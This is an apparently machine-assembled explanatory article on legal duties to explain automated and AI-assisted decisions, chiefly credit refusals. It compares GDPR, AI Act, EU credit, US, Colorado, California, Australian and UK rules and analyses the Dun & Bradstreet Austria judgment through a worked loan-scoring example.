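# Formal and substantive compliance with duties to explain automated decisions

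## Which rules require automated decisions to be explained?

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell a person how or why an organisation reached an automated or AI-assisted decision about them. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia all have such duties, in quite different forms. Formal compliance means supplying what the wording of the rule requires, whether or not that serves the rule's purpose. Substantive compliance means supplying an explanation that lets the person do what the rule is meant to make possible, such as correcting a mistake in the data or contesting the outcome. How much the two differ depends first on what each rule requires and whom it binds.

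A refused loan is the standard example. Someone applies online for €15,000 and a minute later gets an email saying the bank cannot offer credit at this time. The applicant might want to know whether anyone at the bank looked at the application, what information the bank used, whether it was correct, and which facts counted against them. They might also ask what they could change before trying again, whether another person with the same record would have got the loan, and where to object. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another, and no rule described below covers them all.

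### From a score to a refusal

Banks commonly decide loan applications with a scoring model, a formula that turns facts about an applicant into a score estimating how likely they are to repay. The formula is fitted to the records of past borrowers. The decision is automated if the bank decides by the score alone, for example by refusing everyone below 600. It is AI-assisted if an employee considers the score before deciding.

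A hypothetical scoring model subtracts 30 points for each missed payment and 5 points for each €1,000 of card debt, and adds 3 points for each year in the current job. The average applicant has half a missed payment, €4,000 of debt and four years in the job, and scores 640. The refused applicant has two missed payments, €10,000 of debt and nine years in the job, and scores 580.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. In a model this simple, the share is the input's weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. The shares here are −45 for the missed payments, −30 for the debt and +15 for the job, which add up to the 60 points separating this applicant from the average one. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Here, €4,000 less debt would have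 raised the score to 600, and one fewer missed payment would have raised it to 610. The attribution ranks the missed payments first and the debt second, but the applicant can reduce the debt and cannot undo the missed payments.

Many real models combine far more inputs, and the effect of one often depends on the values of others, so nobody can tell from the formula how much each input contributed. The organisation then needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method or text provides afterwards. The European rules use the terms "logic" and "main elements" but name none of these techniques, so the organisation has to work out what would count.

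### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out its provisions on automated decisions side by side. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller, when it collects data from the person or obtains it from elsewhere, to disclose automated decision-making, its significance and its likely consequences for the person, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles anyone who requests access to their data to the same information.

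Although the wording is identical, the timing affects what can be explained. A notice given when data is collected can only describe the system in general, because no decision exists yet. A reply under Article 15 can come after the refusal and address the applicant's own case, but lawyers disputed for years whether it had to do so. The law researcher Sargeant, in *Mind the Gap*, considers the debate largely over since February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people can demand a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result.

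Article 22 goes beyond duties to inform and gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the exceptions: the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or contract must, under Article 22(3), let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

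The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in none of these articles. Recitals are part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no obligations of its own. This is why scholars could read the same text as granting either a very limited right to be informed or a full right to explanation, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts.

When a credit agency computes a score and a bank sends the refusal, it may be unclear which of them made the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that computing the score is itself an Article 22 decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) cites the case for a broad reading of "decision". An agency that the applicant never dealt with may therefore owe them an explanation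 too.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them in summer 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and a deployer uses it. The bank in the example is a deployer, but a bank that builds its own model is both. The heaviest obligations concern high-risk AI systems. For decisions about individuals, the important high-risk uses are those listed in Annex III, which include hiring, school admissions, public benefits, pricing of life and health insurance, and credit scoring (but not the detection of financial fraud).

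Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly, and to give them instructions for use. A refused applicant has no claim under this article and will probably never see the instructions.

Article 86 runs from deployer to affected person, the individual about whom the organisation makes the decision. That person has a right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and what the "main elements" of that decision were. The conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* reproduces in full, are fairly demanding:

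- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system, other than a safety component of critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers the effect adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little when a request under the GDPR succeeds.

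The two articles depend on each other in practice. A bank that bought its scoring system can hardly describe the system's role without the information the provider disclosed under Article 13. Article 26(11) is also relevant because it obliges deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them, and people who do not know about the system will not ask about it.

The most detailed study of Article 86 of the AI Act is *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion by Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) for Austria's social affairs ministry. The European Parliament added the article late, in June 2023, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained a similar provision. It gives individuals a right in a law that otherwise regulates products. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it covers more decisions than GDPR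 Article 22, because a decision can be "on the basis of" an AI system's output even when a human makes it. In their view, any use of the output that could by its nature substantially influence the result is enough, although recital 171 refers more narrowly to decisions based mainly on the output.

Part of their reasoning is that SCHUFA had already widened Article 22, and the legislature would not have passed a rule that added nothing. This argument is a little weak, because Parliament proposed the article half a year before the SCHUFA judgment and may have been working from the older, narrower reading of Article 22. Their conclusion still fits the article's wording better than the alternative.

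### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Under the original timetable, Articles 13 and 86 would both have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, entered into force. It postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product legislation, such as those in medical devices. According to the recitals, this was because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were late. The postponed sections contain Article 13, the deployer duties of Article 26, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

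Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus amends Articles 77 and 95 but none of the articles between them. The Act's amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date of application for every provision without its own date. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since then, and the online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives that date. White & Case also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III, though the obligations it refers to as unaffected are the separate transparency rules of Article 50.

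One difficulty with this reading is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the deferred provisions, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the think tank FPF. A defender of the August date can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so anyone can check whether credit scoring is on it. But Wendehorst and Dorffner, who wrote before the Omnibus and about a different problem, concluded that Article 86 depends on Article 6, so a system that Article 6(3) removes from the high-risk class also falls outside Article 86. If they are right, it is awkward to apply Article 86 while Article 6 has no effect.

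The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is probably the bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Deployers count as operators, and any scoring system that a bank uses in December 2026 will have been on the market or in service before the Chapter III date in December 2027. Taken literally, the clause exempts a private bank from Article 86 for the time being, and perhaps permanently if it keeps the system unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

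While the Omnibus was still a draft, a Dutch parliamentary committee warned that more high-risk systems would never have to meet the Act's rules, and that providers would have an incentive to bring systems to market before the new deadline (Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing, 2026).

As of December 2026, no court or authority appears to have ruled on when Article 86 starts to apply, and the Commission's guidelines on classification, which might have helped, exist only in draft. Even a ruling that the article already applies would not resolve the Article 111(2) problem. Article 15 of the GDPR does not depend on these questions, so it is the better starting point for an applicant refused today.

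### Rules made for credit

The duty in Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) fits the example more closely. It applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then demand human intervention, including a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express their own view and request a review. Member states had to apply national laws implementing the directive from 20 November 2026.

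Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18(8) of the directive applies even when automation is only partial. Its wording is otherwise so close to the GDPR's that *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the directive's explanation should contain.

The United States adopted a different approach much earlier. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, a creditor that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, which either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. The obligation is the same whether the decision came from a loan officer's hunch or a neural network. Sargeant regards this as the better model because it applies regardless of the technology used and because creditors who know they must give reasons have less room to discriminate.

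### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado and California both extend explanation duties well beyond credit on 1 January 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces its AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. California's regulations add detail to its existing privacy statute. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and Colorado adds insurance and essential government services. The two sets of rules differ greatly, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

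Colorado's law covers technology whose output helps to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, provided the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It has no minimum company size. Before a decision, the deployer only has to give conspicuous notice that it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, it must describe in plain language the decision, the part the technology played in it, and the person's rights. The person can then have wrong data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If one of the two missed payments in the loan example was a bookkeeping error, the applicant could have it removed but could not ask the bank to correct the score of 580.

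California's rules cover fewer systems but require more where they apply. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. The technology must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. Before using it, the business must describe the categories of information that affect the output, the role of any human, and what happens to people who opt out. If a person asks afterwards, the business must disclose how the system processed their information, the specific output, and how the business used it. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, subject to exceptions.

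### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is of a different kind. Parliament placed it in the rules on privacy policies, as the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, explains. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making* lists three conditions: an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it; the program uses personal information about an individual; and the decision could reasonably be expected to affect that individual's rights or interests significantly. The duty can therefore apply even where a person makes the final decision, as HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes.

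This duty applies widely but requires little. According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the privacy policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. A refused applicant could learn from the policy that the bank uses software to process repayment histories when deciding on loans. The bank would meet this duty even if the policy told them nothing about their own refusal.

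The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, replaces Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means, and the strict limits remain only for decisions that use special category data such as health or ethnicity. When a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must still inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

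Sargeant objects that this guarantees a procedure without specifying what people must be told, so they may receive general information when they need an explanation of their own case. She adds that British consumers generally have no right to reasons when they are refused credit, so once a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, a refused borrower has little else to rely on.

The table sets out each duty as it stands in December 2026.

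| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Arts 13–14 | Controller | Person whose data it obtains | General information on logic, significance and consequences | May 2018 |
| GDPR Art. 15 | Controller | Person who asks | The same formula, on request, including after a decision | May 2018 |
| GDPR Art. 22(3) | Controller relying on consent or contract | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Human intervention, a hearing, a chance to contest | May 2018 |
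| AI Act Art. 13 | Provider | Deployer | Interpretable design and instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III systems) |
| AI Act Art. 86 | Deployer | Affected person who asks | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on its face; unsettled |
| Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8) | Lender | Consumer who asks | Explanation of the assessment, a hearing, a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
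| US adverse action notice | Creditor | Refused applicant | Specific reasons, or notice of the right to them | Long in force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | Consumer | Notice of use; after an adverse outcome, a plain-language description | 1 January 2027 |
| California regulations | Business above the thresholds | Consumer | Notice before use; on request, the processing, the output and its use | 1 January 2027 |
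| Australian Privacy Principle 1 | Organisation under the privacy principles | The public | Kinds of data and decisions, in the privacy policy | 10 December 2026 |
| UK GDPR Arts 22A–22D | Controller | Person subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, a chance to contest | Act of June 2025, in stages |

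## What is an explanation for, and when does it miss its purpose?

Most of the duties in the table above specify what an organisation must supply, but few state what the affected person should be able to do with it. This hardly matters for formal compliance, which anyone can check by looking for each required element in the letter. Substantive compliance is harder to check because it depends on the explanation, the person and the purpose together, so nobody can assess it without a stated purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a paper about testing explanations, also starts from the premise that what an explanation has to be like depends on its purpose and the context in which people use it.

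Substantive compliance requires only that the person could act on the explanation, whether or not they do. Someone who understands a refusal and sees no grounds for contesting it has had a good explanation. Either kind of compliance can also occur without the other. For example, a clerk who phones a loan applicant to ask whether the two missed payments on file are correct may fully achieve the rule's purpose without sending the required written statement.

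Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, credits the distinction between formal and substantive compliance to "Wachter et al.", probably by mistake. Veldanda lists the cited work, "The right to explanation in the AI act", under Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, but the University of Colorado's records attribute a chapter of that title to Kaminski and Malgieri (2026). The well-known article by Wachter and colleagues on the GDPR, discussed below, draws different distinctions. Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* comes closer to the formal/substantive distinction when it describes purely technical explanations as a "regulatory fiction", that is, "a formal compliance with transparency requirements that lacks substantive effect".

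### Six purposes

Writers disagree about what explanations are for. Grant and Wischik discuss guidance for future conduct, grounds for a challenge, and legitimacy in *Show Us the Data* (2020). The European consumer organisation BEUC wants consumers to be able to judge whether a decision is justified, detect errors or discrimination, and challenge unfair outcomes (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Górski names understanding, contestability and "recourse", meaning knowledge a person can use to get a different result. These lists give about six purposes, each of which requires different information. The table applies them to the loan applicant from the previous section.

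| Purpose | What the applicant needs to learn | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Roughly how the bank reached the refusal | A formula produced a score of 580, and the bank refuses everyone below 600 |
| Correcting wrong data | Every fact the bank used, with its value | Two missed payments, €10,000 of card debt, nine years in the job |
| Contesting the decision | What counted against them, and by what standard | 30 points off for each missed payment, and why the bank thinks that reasonable |
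| Changing future chances | Which facts within their control would have changed the result | €4,000 less debt |
| Exposing discrimination | How the system treats similar people from other groups | Scores and refusals by group, which no single letter contains |
| Respect for the person | That the bank will answer to them for what it did | An honest account, even if nothing can change |

Suppose that one of the two missed payments is a bookkeeping error, and the bank tells the applicant that they would have got the loan with €4,000 less card debt. This explanation is true, short and easy to follow, and it is very useful advice for getting a loan next year. But the applicant might spend months paying off €4,000 to get a loan the bank should already have granted, because without the false entry the score would have been 610. The letter gives them no reason to check their payment record. A plain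 list of the data would have revealed the error at once, though it would not have told the applicant whether to pay off the debt or wait.

An individual letter is least useful for exposing discrimination. It can reveal discrimination when the model uses the protected characteristic itself, as in an example from Górski in which an age of 55 contributes 40% towards the rejection. But if the model uses data that correlates with ethnicity, such as data about the applicant's social network, an accurate letter will mention the network and not ethnicity. The applicant would have to compare many decisions to see the pattern.

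Respect differs from the other five purposes because it does not depend on the explanation having any further use. An applicant with no error to correct and no realistic way to improve their score may still feel entitled to reasons from an institution that turned them down. Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* takes this kind of value seriously. It argues that if some AI decisions cannot be explained, explanations remain as important as before, and organisations should not use such systems where the stakes are high. Respect is also probably the easiest purpose to fake, since a courteous letter can seem respectful without giving any reasons.

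### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide the purpose of the explanation that the GDPR requires. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

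CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had disclosed only a score and the statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, because CK could not understand from this information how the agency had arrived at her score.

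The judgment became final, but CK still got no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused on the ground that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the judgment. CK then sued the city. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out what exactly the agency must do, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

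- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert added a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The court also saw clear signs that the information she already had was false, since it suggested very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

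In February 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The Court first compared the wording of the GDPR in different languages. In Dutch and Portuguese, "meaningful" information is useful; in Romanian it is relevant; in Spanish and Polish it is important; and in German and English the word can suggest both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The Court treated all these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word for procedure and the Polish text a word for principles. The Court used both in its central ruling that CK can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result.

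The Court held that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of this right is to let people effectively exercise their Article 22(3) rights to express their point of view and contest the decision. Someone who cannot understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it does not get the full protection those rights are meant to provide.

Disclosing the algorithm or a complete list of steps is therefore not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of everything the system did is concise and intelligible. The expert in Vienna had instead assumed that the more the agency disclosed, the better informed CK would be. But the Court did not accept complexity as a reason to withhold an explanation. If the actual assessment differed from the result the agency had communicated to CK, the agency must also explain the difference.

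The Court's one practical suggestion in the judgment is that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for use under the GDPR in a 2018 article. The Court says only that the Vienna court "could" accept such a statement, so it has neither required counterfactuals nor approved them for every case.

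The Court ruled that an organisation must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR does not permit this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

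### Is an unhelpful explanation now a breach?

If the purpose of an explanation determines what "meaningful" requires, an organisation that sends a customer a page of equations has broken the law, and it is misleading to say that it complied formally. This is largely correct for Article 15 of the GDPR. A company could once argue that a formula was information about the logic and that the wording required nothing else. That argument fails after C-203/22, and much of what people have called formal compliance with Article 15 is non-compliance.

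The judgment does not close the gap completely, however. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can use it to challenge the decision "in a real, profound and promising way". The CJEU did not adopt this standard. Its reasoning refers to contesting the decision, but the ruling itself requires an explanation of the procedure and principles, using relevant information, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A supervisory authority can assess these properties of the text without asking whether CK, or anyone else, was able to use the explanation.

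It is also a little unclear how much the person has to understand. Paragraph 61 of the judgment refers to understanding which personal data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is much more demanding. The press release has no legal force, but the words "procedure and principles" are hard to make sense of without the "how", so the more demanding reading is probably right.

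An explanation that follows the suggestion about variations can also leave an error in the data hidden. In the loan example, the sentence about €4,000 of debt describes such a variation, but it left the applicant unaware of the false missed payment. The Court answers that a different part of Article 15 already gives people access to their data so that they can check it. This is legally coherent, but the applicant has to know to ask for both the data and the explanation. An applicant who asks only for an explanation may receive one that satisfies the Court and still not learn of the best argument against the refusal.

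The judgment interprets only one article of the GDPR, and it concerns decisions that fall under Article 22. BEUC argues that the GDPR's understanding of the right carries over to the AI Act. This seems plausible, since Article 86 of the AI Act also uses the word "meaningful" and, under recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The argument does not extend to Australia's privacy-policy duty, where an unhelpful statement can still comply formally.

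### The dispute over the GDPR

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made the best-known case against a right to explanation in the GDPR, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Newspapers and researchers were promising the public an explanation of a specific decision after it was made. Wachter and colleagues looked for a right to such an explanation in three places in the GDPR and did not find one.

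They thought the omission of an explanation from Article 22(3) was deliberate. The European Parliament had wanted a binding right to "an explanation of the decision reached", the Council suggested putting it in a recital, and the final text followed the Council. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision is made, so they cannot require an explanation of it. Article 15, which people can invoke after a decision, was the most difficult for their argument. They responded that it only repeats the earlier articles, that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and that a similar right in the 1995 Data Protection Directive had mostly produced general descriptions. German courts, for instance, had let a credit agency withhold its formula, the weights and the comparison groups.

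The article is more cautious than its title. Wachter and colleagues described four ways in which a right to explanation could still come about, and considered two the most plausible. Courts might read the safeguards in Article 22(3) broadly, because a right to contest a decision is meaningless for someone who cannot understand how it was reached. Or courts might find the right in Article 15, which Wachter and colleagues also called "plausible (but unlikely)". The Court of Justice eventually found it in Article 15, contrary to their expectation, but relied on the argument about contesting that they had set out.

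Other scholars disagreed with Wachter and colleagues from the beginning. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles proposed a functional reading of "meaningful information", under which it should at least enable people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. They also thought the separation between system and decision was artificial, since someone who really understands how a system treats its inputs can usually work out what it did with a particular set of them. Malgieri and Comandé argued in the same year for a right to "legibility", which they derived from GDPR Articles 13 to 15 and 22 taken together. The 2025 judgment is much closer to these two papers than to the position of Wachter and colleagues.

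National courts required less explanation in the meantime. Górski, drawing partly on Metikoš and Ausloos's survey of case law, *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025), reports that a court of appeal in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the weights that a system applies across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. These positions are hard to reconcile with C-203/22, which gives people an explanation of the result in their own case as well as of the mechanism.

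In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale accepted that some right to an explanation might exist and instead questioned whether it would help people. It would cover few decisions, and the explanations that machine learning could provide might not be the ones that people or the law wanted. Their main worry was a "transparency fallacy": individuals mostly lack the time and expertise to act on what they learn, just as most people don't read the terms they consent to online. They had more hope for better design, certification, and duties on organisations to assess risks in advance. A court ruling that the right exists does not refute this argument. CK, who had a lawyer, won her point in 2019 and again in 2025, and the Court of Justice then sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

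The existence of a right to an explanation is settled for practical purposes, but the literature does not yet fully reflect this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the EU's right "now has content", whereas Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still calls it controversial. According to *The Right to Explanation* (2025), the GDPR primarily grants rights to information and no substantive right to a detailed explanation. This is compatible with the judgment, under which too much detail is a defect, if the paper means only that the explanation need not be detailed.

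### Explaining the model or justifying the decision

All these positions assume that there is a logic to explain. Grant and Wischik think the GDPR's drafters wrongly pictured a machine that follows rules a person could read in its source code. Machine learning instead finds patterns in large amounts of data. The bank's model subtracts 30 points for a missed payment because past borrowers who missed payments repaid less often, and nobody decided that this was a fair way to treat the present applicant. A lawyer expects a reason to consist of a rule applied to the facts, but the model has weights and a statistical record instead.

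Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the context of justification, the reasons that support it. We judge a verdict by its stated reasons and don't expect the judge to describe the neural activity or wandering thoughts that preceded it. Górski argues that feature attributions and similar methods give people the equivalent of that neural activity rather than the reasons for a decision. These methods were developed to meet developers' needs, and even lawyers who saw their output in earlier studies were unsure what to do with it.

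A refused borrower should get a justification, meaning an argument that connects the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual provisions. For consumer credit, Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive provides some of the material for that argument. It allows lenders to use only relevant and accurate information about a consumer's financial circumstances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A bank would then have to explain why €10,000 of card debt makes a €15,000 loan too risky, which the applicant can dispute in a way that they can't dispute a factor's weight of minus five. Górski expects a bank that buys its scores from an agency to give its own reasons too, as judges must when they rely on an expert.

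This approach has merit, particularly if the purpose is contesting the decision, but a justification can be persuasive without being true. A judge's stated reasons bind the judge to some extent, since a higher court can overturn a verdict whose reasons fail. A bank faces less pressure over its letter, and an employee who writes it after the model has decided can choose whatever reasons sound best. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft such letters from the case file and the technical output, with a layer of logical rules to keep them in check, which would make respectable reasons very easy to produce. The Court's phrase "actually applied" excludes such reasons if they had no part in the decision. Górski asks for a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation, and the proposal is convincing only if both are given.

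Grant and Wischik expect even an honest organisation to have trouble explaining its decisions. A customer who trusts the bank may accept a general explanation, but one who has gone to court will want proof that it is correct. The model's behaviour comes from its training data, so proving the explanation correct eventually requires examining that data, which contains other people's financial histories. Grant and Wischik conclude that the law can provide privacy or explanations but not both. The expert in CK's case did ask for other people's scores. The Court's solution was to have the information disclosed to an authority or judge, who decides what the customer may see. This resembles the private judicial review of evidence that Grant and Wischik had considered and doubted. It protects the other borrowers, but CK must trust someone else to have checked the explanation.

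### In defence of formal rules

Formal rules have advantages over a law that states only its purpose and leaves courts to enforce it. One, raised by Wachter and colleagues, is that it is hard to justify fining an organisation for breaching a duty whose content nobody had made clear beforehand. A bank that must "list the data used, with the source of each item" knows whether it has done so. If the bank must instead enable its customers to contest decisions effectively, it may not find out whether it has complied until a judge rules years later.

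Precise rules can also be cheaper than open standards. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow showed in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules cost more to write, while open standards cost more to apply, because people have to work out what they mean in each case. Rules are therefore cheaper overall where the same situation arises very often, as it does with refused loans. American lenders can use official sample forms with a checklist of reasons, and a regulator can inspect thousands of them in a short time. CK's dispute under an open standard needed an expert and several courts, and the Court of Justice gave its answer more than five years after the first judgment.

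The usual objection to a checklist is that organisations will satisfy it and stop there. How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. For correcting data, a formal rule is nearly sufficient, since a person who receives a complete list of facts and values can check it without further help. A rule could also require lenders to state at least one change within the applicant's control that would have altered the result, although someone would have to decide what the applicant controls. A checklist is much less suited to contesting a decision, because the information a person needs to object depends on what went wrong, which the rule's drafter cannot know in advance.

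## How can a letter give reasons and still not help its reader?

The applicant in the loan example, whose file wrongly shows two missed payments instead of one, asks the bank why it refused the loan. The bank could send any of five letters. All are true, and each arguably satisfies the wording of some rule, but none plainly tells the applicant that the bank would have approved the loan with one fewer missed payment on file.

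### "Your score was below our minimum"

The shortest letter says only that the bank assessed the application automatically and that the score was below its minimum. That explains the software's role, which is one of the two things Article 86 of the AI Act requires. It arguably meets the UK duty to give information about a significant automated decision, because that duty doesn't specify which information. But the applicant doesn't learn why the score was low, so they have nothing to correct or contest.

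In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has for decades required the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to include the principal ones. It says that citing the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, or the lender's internal standards, is not sufficient. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

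The commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons and describes two methods. One compares the applicant with the average applicant, as the feature attribution in the loan example did, which makes missed payments the first reason. The other compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose people who score 600 have on average 1.4 missed payments, €6,000 of debt and three years in their job. Compared with them, the applicant loses 18 points on missed payments and 20 on debt, so debt becomes the first reason. Both rankings are correct, and with only two negative factors the choice between them hardly matters. In a model with forty inputs, however, it can determine which factors appear in the letter at all.

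In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, refused to exempt lenders with more complicated models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular required precise reasons even when a model was too opaque for the lender itself to identify them. The Bureau argued, in a passage quoted in Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022), that law-abiding companies had long used advanced computation and had still given their reasons. This is true of older scoring formulas, but it doesn't show that every newer model can be explained equally well. The Bureau's position is better understood as a condition for using a model than as a claim about what is technically possible.

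A European court would very likely also reject the letter. The credit agency in C-203/22 had told its customer slightly more than this letter does, and the Austrian courts still found a breach. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the Court of Justice's ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

### A list of data categories

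A second letter reads, "We considered your payment history, your existing debts and your employment." In a privacy policy, this sentence would cover the kinds of information that Australia's new duty requires and supply part of the general notice under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR. But it is a poor answer to a refused applicant because it contains no values, so the applicant can't see that the bank counted two missed payments. It is also slightly misleading, because it lists employment alongside factors that counted against them, when their nine years in one job raised their score. The applicant may then worry about the wrong thing.

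The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has explained in some detail why such a list isn't enough. It published draft guidance on the right to an explanation on 21 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises the draft, which separates a general explanation from a specific one. The organisation gives the general explanation to everyone, usually before the decision, and it must cover the categories of data and how much weight the factors carry overall. The specific explanation is for a person who asks about their own case. It must contain:

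- the personal data that served as factors in the decision
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in this decision and any intermediate scores
- how the data relate to the outcome

The category list lacks the weights, so it would fall short even as a general explanation. As a reply to an access request, it would fail on all three points. The bank would have a month to send a better reply, or up to three months if the case is complex, according to the description of the 31-page draft in PPC Land (2026), a trade publication.

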